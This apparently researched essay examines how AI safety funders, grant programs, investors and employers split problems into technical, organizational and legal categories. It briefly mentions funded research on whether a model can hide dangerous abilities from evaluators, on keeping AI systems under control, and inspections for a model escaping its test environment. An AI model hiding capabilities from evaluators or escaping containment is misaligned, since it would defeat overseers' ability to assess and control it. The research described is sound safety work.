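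In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) criticized their own field. People using the "i-frame" look for the source of a social problem in individuals, while those using the "s-frame" look for it in the surrounding system of rules and institutions. Both men had worked mostly on individual remedies for about two decades, and they now thought this work had helped companies that oppose regulation. Their distinction differs from the one between technical, organizational and legal problems, but two of their arguments apply directly to research funding. First, researchers who study nudges have less time and money for anything else. Second, policymakers who treat randomized trials as the best evidence will tend to favor remedies that are easy to randomize. A tax office can send different letters to different taxpayers, but it can rarely give half of them a different tax system.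 The paper gives no data on grants for either argument.

Chater and Loewenstein also cite DellaVigna and Linos, who found that nudges published in academic journals had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 across all 126 trials run by two large US nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which could also inflate the effects reported in experiments on crowding out.

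In replies printed by the journal, Michael Hallsworth, Cass Sunstein and Thaler thought the concern misplaced or exaggerated, and another commentary objected to looking only for negative spillovers when one action can also encourage the next. The evidence that Chater and Loewenstein cite is mixed. A 2019 meta-analysis of environmental behavior found that one green action slightly reduced support for policy but increased people's intentions to do more. In their response to the replies, Chater and Loewenstein put more weight on conflicts of interest. They argued that many problems with well-known remedies persist because some powerful group benefits from them. If so, a company may promote a description of a problem because it protects the company's business, and who has money would partly determine how the problem is described.

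The most direct challenge comes from Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. They randomly assigned 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students to rate lists of climate policies that were mostly lifestyle changes, mostly government measures, or an equal mix. In a second experiment, 624 Australian adults rated only lifestyle changes, rated only government measures, or took a science quiz. The lists made no significant difference to support for government policies or to views about who was responsible. In a correlational part of the study, Australian adults who reported seeing more individual solutions in daily life supported climate policy slightly less, but that could be because people who dislike regulation notice individual solutions more.

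Ghasemi and colleagues were following up *Costly Distractions*, in which Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that individual and systemic perspectives compete for limited attention. In that paper's five experiments, people who had seen individual remedies proposed more of them and rated systemic ones as less effective. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that asking participants for their own ideas led them to repeat what they had just read. They also note that Americans may think about such policies differently from Australians and Iranians.

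The results may also conflict because the 2019 experiments let participants choose the nudge, while the Iranian and Australian participants only rated a list. Perhaps one remedy reduces support for another only when it is available as a substitute and people think it is enough. That would fit the finding that accurate information about the nudge restored support for the tax. It would also mean that technical research on AI might weaken support for legislation, but only if lawmakers came to believe that the research would solve the problem by itself.

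### Existential risk and AI's immediate harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested whether warnings that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe distract from harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics often say. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read no headlines. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

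Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. The main exception was in the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, it rose by 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from that result's p-value rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points, so headlines about catastrophe seem unlikely to distract the public much from immediate harms. However, the experiments ran between February and June 2024, and people have heard much more about AI since then.

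*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum commentary, took the result to show that the distraction claim is false. That is close to right for public concern, since people can worry more about two things at once, but a funder with a fixed budget can spend more on one problem only by spending less on another. The headlines also varied the harm without specifying a remedy. Someone afraid of a catastrophe might want a treaty, and someone worried about bias might want better training data.

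Work on AI messaging since then has mostly been about what gets people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise public concern more than messages about extinction. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or campaign organizations, which have a practical interest in the answer. Greater concern also doesn't show whether people would choose a research grant or a new law.

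### How reviewers score proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition in medical research. They randomly assigned 150 proposals among 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that this closeness affects the score. Highly novel proposals also scored lower, but the experiment could not randomly assign novelty, so those proposals may have been weaker in other ways.

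This result complicates the idea that a profession favors its own work. If it held for safety research, machine learning specialists would be harsher than outsiders on a technical safety proposal, perhaps because they see more of its flaws. But these reviewers were all judging medical research. A machine learning specialist reading a proposal about liability law is much further outside their field than these reviewers were, and may not think the project belongs in the competition.

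The larger studies are correlational. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants list the fields their project belongs to, and the researchers measured how far apart those fields were. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to be funded, even after the researchers adjusted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. This is discouraging for sociotechnical proposals, which almost by definition combine distant fields. Reviewers may undervalue such work, or it may be harder to do well, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

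*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (Hoppe et al., 2019) covers applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 2011 to 2015. About 11% of applications from Black scientists succeeded, compared with about 18% of those from white scientists. Topic choice accounted for more than a fifth of the gap. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, which won awards less often than research on biological mechanisms. Lauer and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2021 and found that reviewers had scored the less successful topics about as well as others, but those topics mostly went to institutes within the agency that funded a smaller share of their applications. The difference in award rates is therefore weak evidence that reviewers prefer research on mechanisms, or that they would prefer research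 on algorithms to research on institutions.

### What carries over to AI safety funders

None of these studies tested people who award AI safety grants, and none compared technical, organizational and legal descriptions of the same AI failure. A single word would probably affect a funder less than it affected participants in the crime experiments, because a funder reads a full proposal and often discusses it with colleagues. Crowding out is harder to dismiss, because policy school alumni were about as susceptible to it as everyone else.

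Lauer's finding carries over most easily because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for technical AI safety and $10 million for AI governance, and receives equally good proposals requesting $40 million for technical work and $100 million for governance. It can fund 25% of the amount requested for technical work and 10% of the amount requested for governance. A project that honestly fits either program is then two and a half times as likely to be funded under the technical label, even if every reviewer is fair. The foundation could check for this by sending such projects to both panels and comparing the scores with the awards.

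## Grant programs: their rules and their spending

A foundation that splits its budget between technical and governance work can unintentionally give equally good proposals unequal chances of funding. Other funders write unequal treatment into their rules, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for much of the country's academic research, did in its cybersecurity program in 2013.

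### A lower ceiling for social science

NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2013) asked researchers to submit each proposal under a "perspective". The Trustworthy Computing Systems perspective covered cryptography, software, and system design and testing. The Social, Behavioral and Economic perspective covered research on people, organizations, markets and society, including incentives and institutions that would make attacks rarer or less harmful. Researchers could combine these two perspectives but had to say which was primary. A third perspective, for education, had its own rules. There was no legal perspective, so a study of who should pay for a breach would probably have gone under the social one, as would a study of how companies install patches.

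That choice limited how much they could ask for. NSF offered Small awards of up to $500,000, Medium awards of up to $1.2 million and Frontier awards of up to $10 million, and it accepted a Frontier proposal only if computing was the primary perspective. A project that was mainly social science therefore had a ceiling of $1.2 million, about an eighth of the ceiling for a technical one. (Both figures leave out an optional supplement for putting results into practice.)

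NSF expected to make 73 awards that year, worth up to $74.5 million in total. Two would be Frontier awards, which the rule closed to projects that were mainly social science. Under the program's limits on award size, those two could have totaled anywhere from $2.4 million to $20 million, or 3% to 27% of the budget.

NSF allowed a Frontier project to be an intensive effort on one problem in one discipline, so a team of cryptographers could apply for $10 million to work on a single deep question. A team of economists with an equally deep question could join a Frontier project only if social science was secondary.

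Social scientists also had to meet a requirement that the computing perspective did not include. If social science was a project's primary perspective, the project had to contribute theory or methods to the social sciences as well as help make cyberspace more secure. A project that only applied existing social science might instead fit under computing as "human factors research". For example, a researcher might use standard ideas about how organizations pass on information to study why a security alert, like the one at Equifax, never reached the person who needed it. Unless the study improved on those ideas, NSF's rules pointed toward classifying it as a computing project.

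A count of awards by perspective would therefore overstate the amount of purely technical work. Researchers had to begin their titles with an abbreviation for the perspective, so such a count is possible in principle, but NSF planned its awards by size and set no target for either perspective. The count would also miss the proposals that social scientists never wrote because the ceiling was too low for their projects.

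NSF may have had good reasons for the rule. It described social research on cybersecurity as "nascent" and invited proposals for workshops to develop it. Perhaps few teams in 2013 could have spent $10 million well, and a survey usually costs less than building and testing a large computer system. If so, the small size of the field explains the ceiling. But a low ceiling also makes it harder for a small field to grow, so the rule could have kept the field small for longer.

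The current version of the program, NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* (2025), has no perspectives. It suggests five research topics, which researchers may combine or go beyond. One topic, "human aspects", includes the legal, political and cultural sides of cybersecurity. The list of relevant disciplines now includes law and policy. All research proposals have the same $1.2 million limit and must offer something that other researchers can use, whether a theory, a method or a tool.

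NSF reached this equality by dropping the largest awards. The limit for social science is still $1.2 million, as in 2013, but inflation has made that worth considerably less.

Comparing the program's grantees before and after the change would come close to the best available test, in which a real funder reclassifies the same problems. But NSF changed the ceiling along with the labels, so if social scientists now receive a larger share, either change could be the reason. The expected budget also fell, to $60 million a year. And NSF may have dropped the perspectives before 2025, since the 2025 version's revision notes mention replacing a "CORE" designation but not the perspectives.

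### What AI safety funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, also separates technical work from governance but sets no such ceiling. The organization was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its AI fund has one head for technical AI safety and another for governance and policy, according to a copy of the fund's page on the website Longterm Wiki.

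Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research offered about $40 million over five months, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Most of its 21 research areas called for experiments on language models, such as testing whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from the people evaluating it. Three areas had a higher bar: designing more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to making superintelligent systems safe. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so what the evaluators already knew helped determine which problems became priorities.

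Coefficient Giving sent other proposals to a separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. That request covered technical mechanisms for governance, government policy, AI companies' policies, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis. It set no maximum grant size, and a first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. An applicant could therefore expect roughly similar sums under either label.

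The two requests differed more in whom they welcomed. The technical one encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply and offered money for starting new research organizations, though with a higher bar. The governance one preferred researchers with a track record who worked with an established institution, and put most new organizations out of scope. A talented newcomer would therefore have found it easier to get started by proposing technical work. The requests may have differed because a weak experiment mostly wastes money, whereas an inexperienced policy group can also annoy the officials whom everyone else in the field needs to persuade.

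Coefficient has since narrowed this difference. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A related appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lists policy development in neglected countries among the gaps for founders to fill.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has asked for quite different kinds of research across its programs. Its *Grants* page describes a program of "systemic safety" grants, now closed to applications, for research on how AI interacts with its social, economic and technical surroundings, such as financial markets and hospitals. The program's approach was close to a sociotechnical one, and it encouraged researchers, policymakers and companies to work together. The institute chose 20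 projects.

The institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, which most researchers consider a technical problem. It is a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's grantmakers from the charitable funding platform Manifund. AI companies can use alignment research in their own products, which may be one reason they contribute. They have less to gain from a study that finds their products make markets unstable.

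Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research and gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Its 2026 funding calls covered trustworthy AI, the safety of AI agents that interact with one another, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Legal research would not fit easily under any of these topics.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, uses a category that doesn't fit the usual division. Its "AI resilience" program covers defenses against biological threats, defenses against cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. A vaccine, a software patch and a rule about children's use of chatbots could all count as resilience. In June 2026 the foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in grants under the program, but by November it had not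 published a list of them, so outsiders can't tell how much is for technical work.

Some funders favor legal remedies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, expected to distribute about $64 million in its main 2026 round. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, along with technical projects such as controls built into hardware. Two other funders that Manifund lists, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, each planned to give up to about $100 million in 2026. Governance is Macroscopic's only named AI program, while Astralis funds international cooperation and governance as well as safety research.

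Policy grants can be harder to make, however. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after nine years of small AI safety grants, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, grants to companies and grants for "policy-adjacent" work. This supports the suggestion that funders sometimes choose technical work because it causes them less trouble, regardless of what kind of problem they think it is. But this is one fund's experience, and two of the three sources of friction had nothing to do with policy.

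### New names

If labels affect where money goes, renaming an institution should change what it funds. In February 2025 the UK government's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and later that year the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British institute's grants did shift toward security, in line with its new name. It announced the systemic safety program under its old name, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On March 5, 2025, weeks after the renaming, it opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on "AI security challenges", giving cyberattacks and misuse as examples. Work on the fund probably began before the new name was public, so the same change of priorities may have led to both.

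The shift was also incomplete. The Challenge Fund accepts other topics in AI safety, and its description still mentions failures in hospitals and energy grids. The Alignment Project operates under the new name but addresses loss of control over AI systems, which is the oldest concern of the safety field and has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. One estimate puts the institute's budget at about £50 million a year, but the figure isn't divided by topic, so it doesn't measure how much spending shifted.

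In the United States, the renamed center now works with NSF and the defense research agency DARPA on AI Forge, a program that pays universities to study interpretability, robustness and ways to keep AI systems under control. Awards are about $1.5 million for one year. The research is recognizably technical AI safety under another name. Schmidt Sciences similarly renamed its work from "AI Safety Science" to "Science of Trustworthy AI", and it still supports technical research by academics. These cases suggest that a funder can stop using the word "safety" and continue to fund safety research.

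A different kind of relabeling puts governance work under a technical heading. "Technical governance" usually means using engineering to make rules workable, for instance by finding a way to verify how much computing power a company has used. It is the first subject area listed in Coefficient's governance request. The examples given there, testing AI models and protecting their internal parameters from theft, could just as easily appear in a technical request.

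FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, and one of its funders describe the same team differently. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced a "technical governance division" that would work with policymakers to develop ways to check AI developers' safety claims and help create standards. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the funder's record of the main grant, which provides $28.7 million over three years for expanding the technical research team, training programs and "a governance team".

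Both descriptions are accurate, since the team will do engineering to support rules. The case shows how governance researchers could rename themselves to qualify for technical money without being noticed, though that didn't happen here because FAR.AI was starting something new. Neither announcement gives the governance team's share of the grant, so anyone sorting grants into technical and governance would have to put the whole $28.7 million in one category or guess at a split.

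### Adding up the grants

Any total for the field rests on many such guesses. One of the more detailed attempts at a total, a dataset on the history of AI safety published in July 2026, records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, with a year, an organization, a source and a research track for each. To avoid counting the same dollar twice, its compiler separated itemized grants (single awards with a recipient and an amount) from funders' annual totals. The compiler also separated pledges and equity investments. The itemized grants add up to $763.6 million.

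About $680 million of that is assigned to a track. Nearly half, $326.1 million, is for field-building, which means training, fellowships, events and organizations that enlarge a research field. Evaluations, or tests of what AI models can do and how they behave, received $96.7 million, and interpretability received only about $1 million. The remaining $256 million is split between governance and all the other tracks.

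These numbers don't reliably rank what funders care about, because they depend on how the compiler classified each grant. The compiler filed the £100 million (about $125 million) that Britain gave the taskforce behind its AI institute under field-building, but filed the money for Canada's and Australia's institutes under evaluations. Testing models is a large part of the British institute's work, so its money could reasonably go under evaluations too. Evaluations would then have $222 million and field-building $201 million, reversing their order.

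The $1 million figure for interpretability is an even less reliable measure of support. Seven of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's $40 million technical request are about making models more transparent. Organizations such as FAR.AI also do interpretability research with grants that cover their technical work in general. The total doesn't include research paid for by general grants, so it mostly reflects how few grant descriptions contain the word "interpretability".

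In the dataset, yearly governance spending rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. The compiler's description of this rise omits the figure for 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Without that grant, which is three times the governance figure for 2023, it seems that governance spending was negligible until recently and then nearly caught up. Technical spending was also uneven. OpenAI received $30 million of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy gave for technical safety in 2017.

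The dataset's compiler warned that the number of events in a period measures how thoroughly the data were collected, and may not measure how much happened. Excluding grants, the dataset has 9 events for 2005 to 2013 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026, partly because the recent entries come from detailed searches of original sources while the earlier ones come mostly from retrospectives. The compiler recommended money as a better guide to activity, but the money figures also depend on how thoroughly the data were collected, since the total for field-building grew when later searches found more government programs.

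The $763.6 million comes from only 79 entries, and many of these are not single awards. Some are annual totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended 88 grants in 2025. Others are announced budgets that a government may never spend in full, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years. Manifund's database, Trace, listed more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion in November 2026, although it covers a few more months and includes some rough estimates.

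Governments account for about $339 million of the itemized total, or 44%, nearly all of it since 2023. The compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 now looks doubtful, because Coefficient alone has since reported commitments of $519 million for 2024 and 2025, more than the roughly $335 million in grants that the dataset lists from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026.

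### Coefficient's totals and the place of policy

This funder's 2024 total can vary widely depending on what the category includes. The dataset puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving that year at about $28 million, based on the funder's public grants database, and notes that the funder's own figure was about $50 million. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported commitments of $168 million for the same year, but that figure covers technical AI safety, security and field-building together.

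| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $28 million | Technical safety, from the public database |
| 2024 | about $50 million | Technical safety, by the funder's own account |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $324.3 million | Public database of the AI fund, which includes policy grants |
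| 2025 | $409.3 million | The same, plus a second fund for catastrophic risks |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | Technical safety, security and field-building |

The largest 2024 figure, $168 million, is six times the smallest, $28 million. If the $168 million is comparable with the $50 million for technical research, security and field-building account for the other $118 million or so, more than twice as much as technical research. The two figures may not be comparable, since a commitment can cover several years and the funder may have counted grants at different dates. Still, a critic could cite $28 million to argue that Coefficient neglected technical safety in 2024, and a supporter could cite $168 million for what sounds like nearly the same thing.

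The announcement's three categories don't include policy, so the $351 million and the expected $1 billion probably leave out most direct policy grants. Some policy work could still be counted, such as a fellowship for future policy advisers. Coefficient Giving says its request for capacity-building projects, which are closely related to field-building, covers people who want to work in AI governance and policy as well as technical research. The announcement also highlights a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress and economics. Luke Muehlhauser, the head of governance and policy, was one of the two people who recommended that grant, but Oehlsen doesn't say whether it is part of the same portfolio.

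The public database includes policy grants. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* shows $11.5 million over two years for a policy think tank, filed under the same AI fund as technical research. But subtracting the technical total from the fund's total doesn't give the amount for policy, because the fund's public total for 2025 is $324.3 million, less than the $351 million that Coefficient reported without mentioning policy. This is at least partly because the database is incomplete. Manifund found that several of the largest 2026 grants were missing from it, including one of $160 million, and that the totals changed from fortnight to fortnight as staff added or reclassified grants.

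So these figures can't show what share of Coefficient's AI money goes to governance. The individual grants it has publicized in 2026 lean heavily toward technical work: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The think tank's $11.5 million is small by comparison. But the three technical grants come from an announcement about the technical portfolio, and Coefficient said in its governance request that it expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026 too.

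The growth is hard to attribute to classification. Coefficient's commitments for technical safety, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The category's name did not change over that period. Oehlsen gave other reasons for the growth, chiefly that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that new donors may soon enter the field, so organizations should expand now to be ready for their money. Classification could still affect how a funder divides such an increase.

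Coefficient's main constraint, according to Oehlsen, is its own staff's time. Some work also goes unfunded because few people send promising applications for it, according to Coefficient's appeal for founders. The appeal's examples include computer security, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and policy, so the shortage affects both technical and nontechnical work. If the appeal is right, a funder that wants more legal or organizational research can't get it just by adding a category to its application form. It also has to find or train people who can do the work, and many of them will want to know that there will be jobs in the field afterward.

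## Venture investment and hiring

Companies create many of the jobs open to AI safety researchers, and young companies usually pay their first staff with venture investment. Unlike foundations, venture investors aim to profit, which they do only if they can sell their shares for more than they paid. For that, the company usually needs customers.

### What an investor can buy

An invented example shows roughly how many customers a safety startup needs to justify venture investment. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a fifth of a startup that has a 10% chance of succeeding and will otherwise be worthless. To break even on average, the investor needs the company to be worth $500 million if it succeeds, since 10% of a fifth of $500 million is $10 million. If buyers value such companies at ten times their yearly revenue, the startup has to reach $50 million a year, or 500 customers paying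 $100,000 each. A real investor would want a higher value, because the example leaves out the years of waiting and the new shares that later investors will receive.

Few safety problems have a remedy with 500 paying customers. Those that do tend to harm the organizations that would buy the remedy, and to harm each of them in much the same way. The seller can also withhold the remedy from anyone who doesn't pay. Attacks on companies' chatbots are one example. The risk that competing AI developers will all skimp on testing doesn't meet these conditions, because each developer would benefit mostly from the others' testing and has little reason to pay for its own.

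Non-technical safety problems can qualify for venture investment, and many technical ones don't. The programmers who fixed the flaw in Apache Struts gave their fix away. Mathematical work on idealized agents, one of the oldest branches of technical AI safety, has no obvious buyer.

### From security to interpretability

The dataset behind the $763.6 million grant total also lists $268.5 million in venture money for five companies.

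| Company | Amount | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million | Software that scans AI models and applications for weaknesses |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million | Detection of attacks on AI models |
| Goodfire | $50 million | Interpretability tools |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | Testing and protecting models against attack |
| Lakera | $20 million | Filters for malicious instructions to chatbots |

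Four of the five are security companies, and they received 81% of the money. They had an advantage over other safety startups because corporate security departments already bought scanners and filters. The compiler counted five rounds, but the Protect AI figure is the sum of three rounds, for $13.5 million, $35 million and $60 million. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. Both buyers are large security vendors that sell firewalls, so part of what the dataset calls AI safety is now a product line in ordinary computer security.

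Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the others. In February 2026, the interpretability company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The dataset runs to June 2026 but omits this second round. Including it brings the venture total to $418.5 million, of which Goodfire received almost half. Investors put $200 million into Goodfire, while the dataset records $1 million in interpretability grants, so looking at grants alone would suggest that funders had neglected the subject.

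It is hard to say how much of that money is for safety. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of the second round, describes a platform with two main uses. One is to change how models behave, and Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations, or false statements, this way. The other is scientific discovery, and Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente. Goodfire calls interpretability "the most important technical problem of our generation", and its founders may well care most about safety, but a hospital that wants biomarkers would be paying for those rather than for safety. The investment supports safety research mainly because the same tools serve both purposes.

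At Goodfire, too, money and experts attracted each other. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind, and others gave up startups, nonprofits or academic careers. They worked for months in a windowless room at an investor's premises. The founders therefore seem to have chosen the problem before the large funding rounds, which then let them hire more people. By one count, the company had 29 staff in 2025.

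### Compliance, audits and insurance

Companies that help others follow procedures haven't struggled to raise money, so investors don't simply prefer technical problems. Many large customers won't buy software from a vendor that can't show it handles data carefully, so American accountants offer a standard audit called SOC 2. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls, such as who can see customer data and how staff respond to an incident. For a Type II report, the firm also checks that the controls worked over a period of months. Goodfire announced a SOC 2 Type II certification in May 2026.

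The problem here is organizational because the remedy lies mostly in procedures and authority. Vanta, which sells software for preparing for such audits, raised $150 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $4.15 billion. Goodfire raised the same amount in its second round, at less than a third of that valuation. An organizational problem can attract venture money once customers insist on proof that a company has dealt with it.

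However, Vanta sells software, while the accountants who examine the evidence and sign the report sell their time. Software is easier to sell to many more customers, so investors have a reason to favor the parts of an organizational problem that engineers can automate, which may not be the most important parts. At Equifax, software could easily have confirmed that a patching deadline existed, but finding out that nobody enforced it would have required a better test.

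Insurance similarly turns legal problems into products, because companies have more reason to buy it if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sets standards for AI agents and insures businesses against the agents' mistakes, raised $15 million in 2025. That is a tenth of Goodfire's second round, but it was early funding for a new company, so the comparison is weak evidence of which problem investors prefer. Like the Equifax settlement, laws and accords can also create customers for auditors.

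Philanthropists may have to fund safety work that nobody is required to pay for. Manifund lists a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as the model escaping from its test environment. AI companies can afford inspectors, so the need for a prize suggests that they don't yet see enough benefit in inspecting one another.

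### Why Coefficient Giving gives its shares away

Philanthropists can also invest in companies, and Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments in the coming years. Coefficient wants to support for-profit companies because they do some of the most important work on AI safety and biosecurity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although grants will remain Coefficient's main way of giving.

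On October 22, 2026, Coefficient announced that by default it would donate any equity from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, its main donors' foundation, would then have a financial interest in the companies. Coefficient chose this arrangement because it also funds AI policy work and wants that work to be credibly independent of the companies it would affect.

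A funder's investments can influence how it classifies a safety problem. If it owned part of a company selling technical safeguards, it could profit from describing a problem as technical, even if a law would work better. This policy of giving the shares away removes that motive, but staff may still feel attached to a company they chose, and "by default" leaves room for exceptions. The investments are also limited to problems that a company is willing to work on.

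For the rest, Coefficient Giving has borrowed some of the venture investors' methods. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and divides its funding into pre-seed, seed and scale stages. Gusfield would have meant something else by owning a problem, but the two meanings may overlap here, because a problem without a recognized group of experts is also unlikely to have a company working on it.

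Other funders depend on AI companies in ways that are harder to undo. In September 2026 The Next Web pointed out that money for the field comes from the same few companies, whether founders, employees or the companies give it. The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is a stake of about 25% in OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. The foundation has funded work on detecting biological threats at SecureBio, a nonprofit that also has an AI team. A SecureBio staff member openly asked whether the AI team might criticize OpenAI less in the hope of another grant, and cited the team's separate leadership and budget as protection. The Astralis Foundation avoids the question by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

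### Whom employers advertise for

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, runs a job board for roles it thinks could help with problems such as catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff tag each posting with the main skills it requires. An analysis of 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from March 2023 to March 2026 can be used to compare types of employer.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering |
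|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 39.1% | 33.0% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 40.4% | 74.9% | 11.7% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 29.8% | not published |
| All postings | 3,654 | 43.0% | 24.4% | 20.7% |

The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A posting can have several tags, and the last row also includes universities and many small companies.

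AI companies advertised for engineers and most public bodies for policy staff. This could be because each kind of employer described safety in its own terms, or just because they did different work, since a ministry drafts rules and an AI company runs servers. The UK institute is more informative because it is a government body that tests AI models. It asked for software engineering in its postings almost three times as often as other public bodies did, and for policy about half as often. The sector alone therefore doesn't determine whom an employer wants, since the British government gave the institute a technical task and the institute looked for people who could do it.

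That could be an effect of classification, but testing models requires engineers whatever the government calls the problem. The institute's name change in February 2025 could offer a better test, because the share of security jobs should have risen afterward if the label matters. The analysis combines all three years, so it can't show whether that happened.

Information security was the most common tag at the AI companies, appearing on 48.7% of postings, compared with about 12% everywhere else. This probably reflects the job board's choices as much as the companies'. Any business with valuable secrets hires people to protect them. 80,000 Hours includes these jobs in AI safety and security, presumably because a stolen model could do great harm, but the companies may regard them as ordinary corporate security.

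Legal skills appear in only 44 postings, or 1.2%. Few of these are for purely legal work, as 27 also have the policy tag and 25 the research tag. AI governance employers seem to mostly want policy generalists. The field could still have more lawyers than this count implies, because a lawyer can take a job tagged "policy", and lawyers who sue AI companies or advise them on compliance may never look at this board.

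Of the 349 leadership postings, more than half called for management skills and a third for policy skills, but only 8.6% called for research skills and 2.9% for software engineering. The field spends much of its money on technical research, yet it apparently advertises for leaders with management skills far more often than for leaders with research skills. But the tags cover only the main skills for each job, so a posting for a head of research might be tagged "management" and not "research" because the research skills are assumed. Organizations also fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

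### How the job board shapes its own data

*Understanding trends in our AI job postings* gives further reasons for caution. The 80,000 Hours job board posted an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, but its staff had also become better at finding them. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, when governments began working seriously on AI safety and around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or the board may have looked harder for their advertisements, and the numbers would look the same in either case.

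Changes in the tags can also create apparent trends. The board tagged strategy jobs as "operations" until mid-2024, when it introduced a separate strategy tag. Anyone who compared operations jobs before and after could mistake the new tag's effect for a fall in demand.

The number of job postings can also differ from the number of hires, since one advertisement may lead to several hires or none. An employer may need people without advertising. Coefficient Giving, for example, is short of staff time, but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October 2026.

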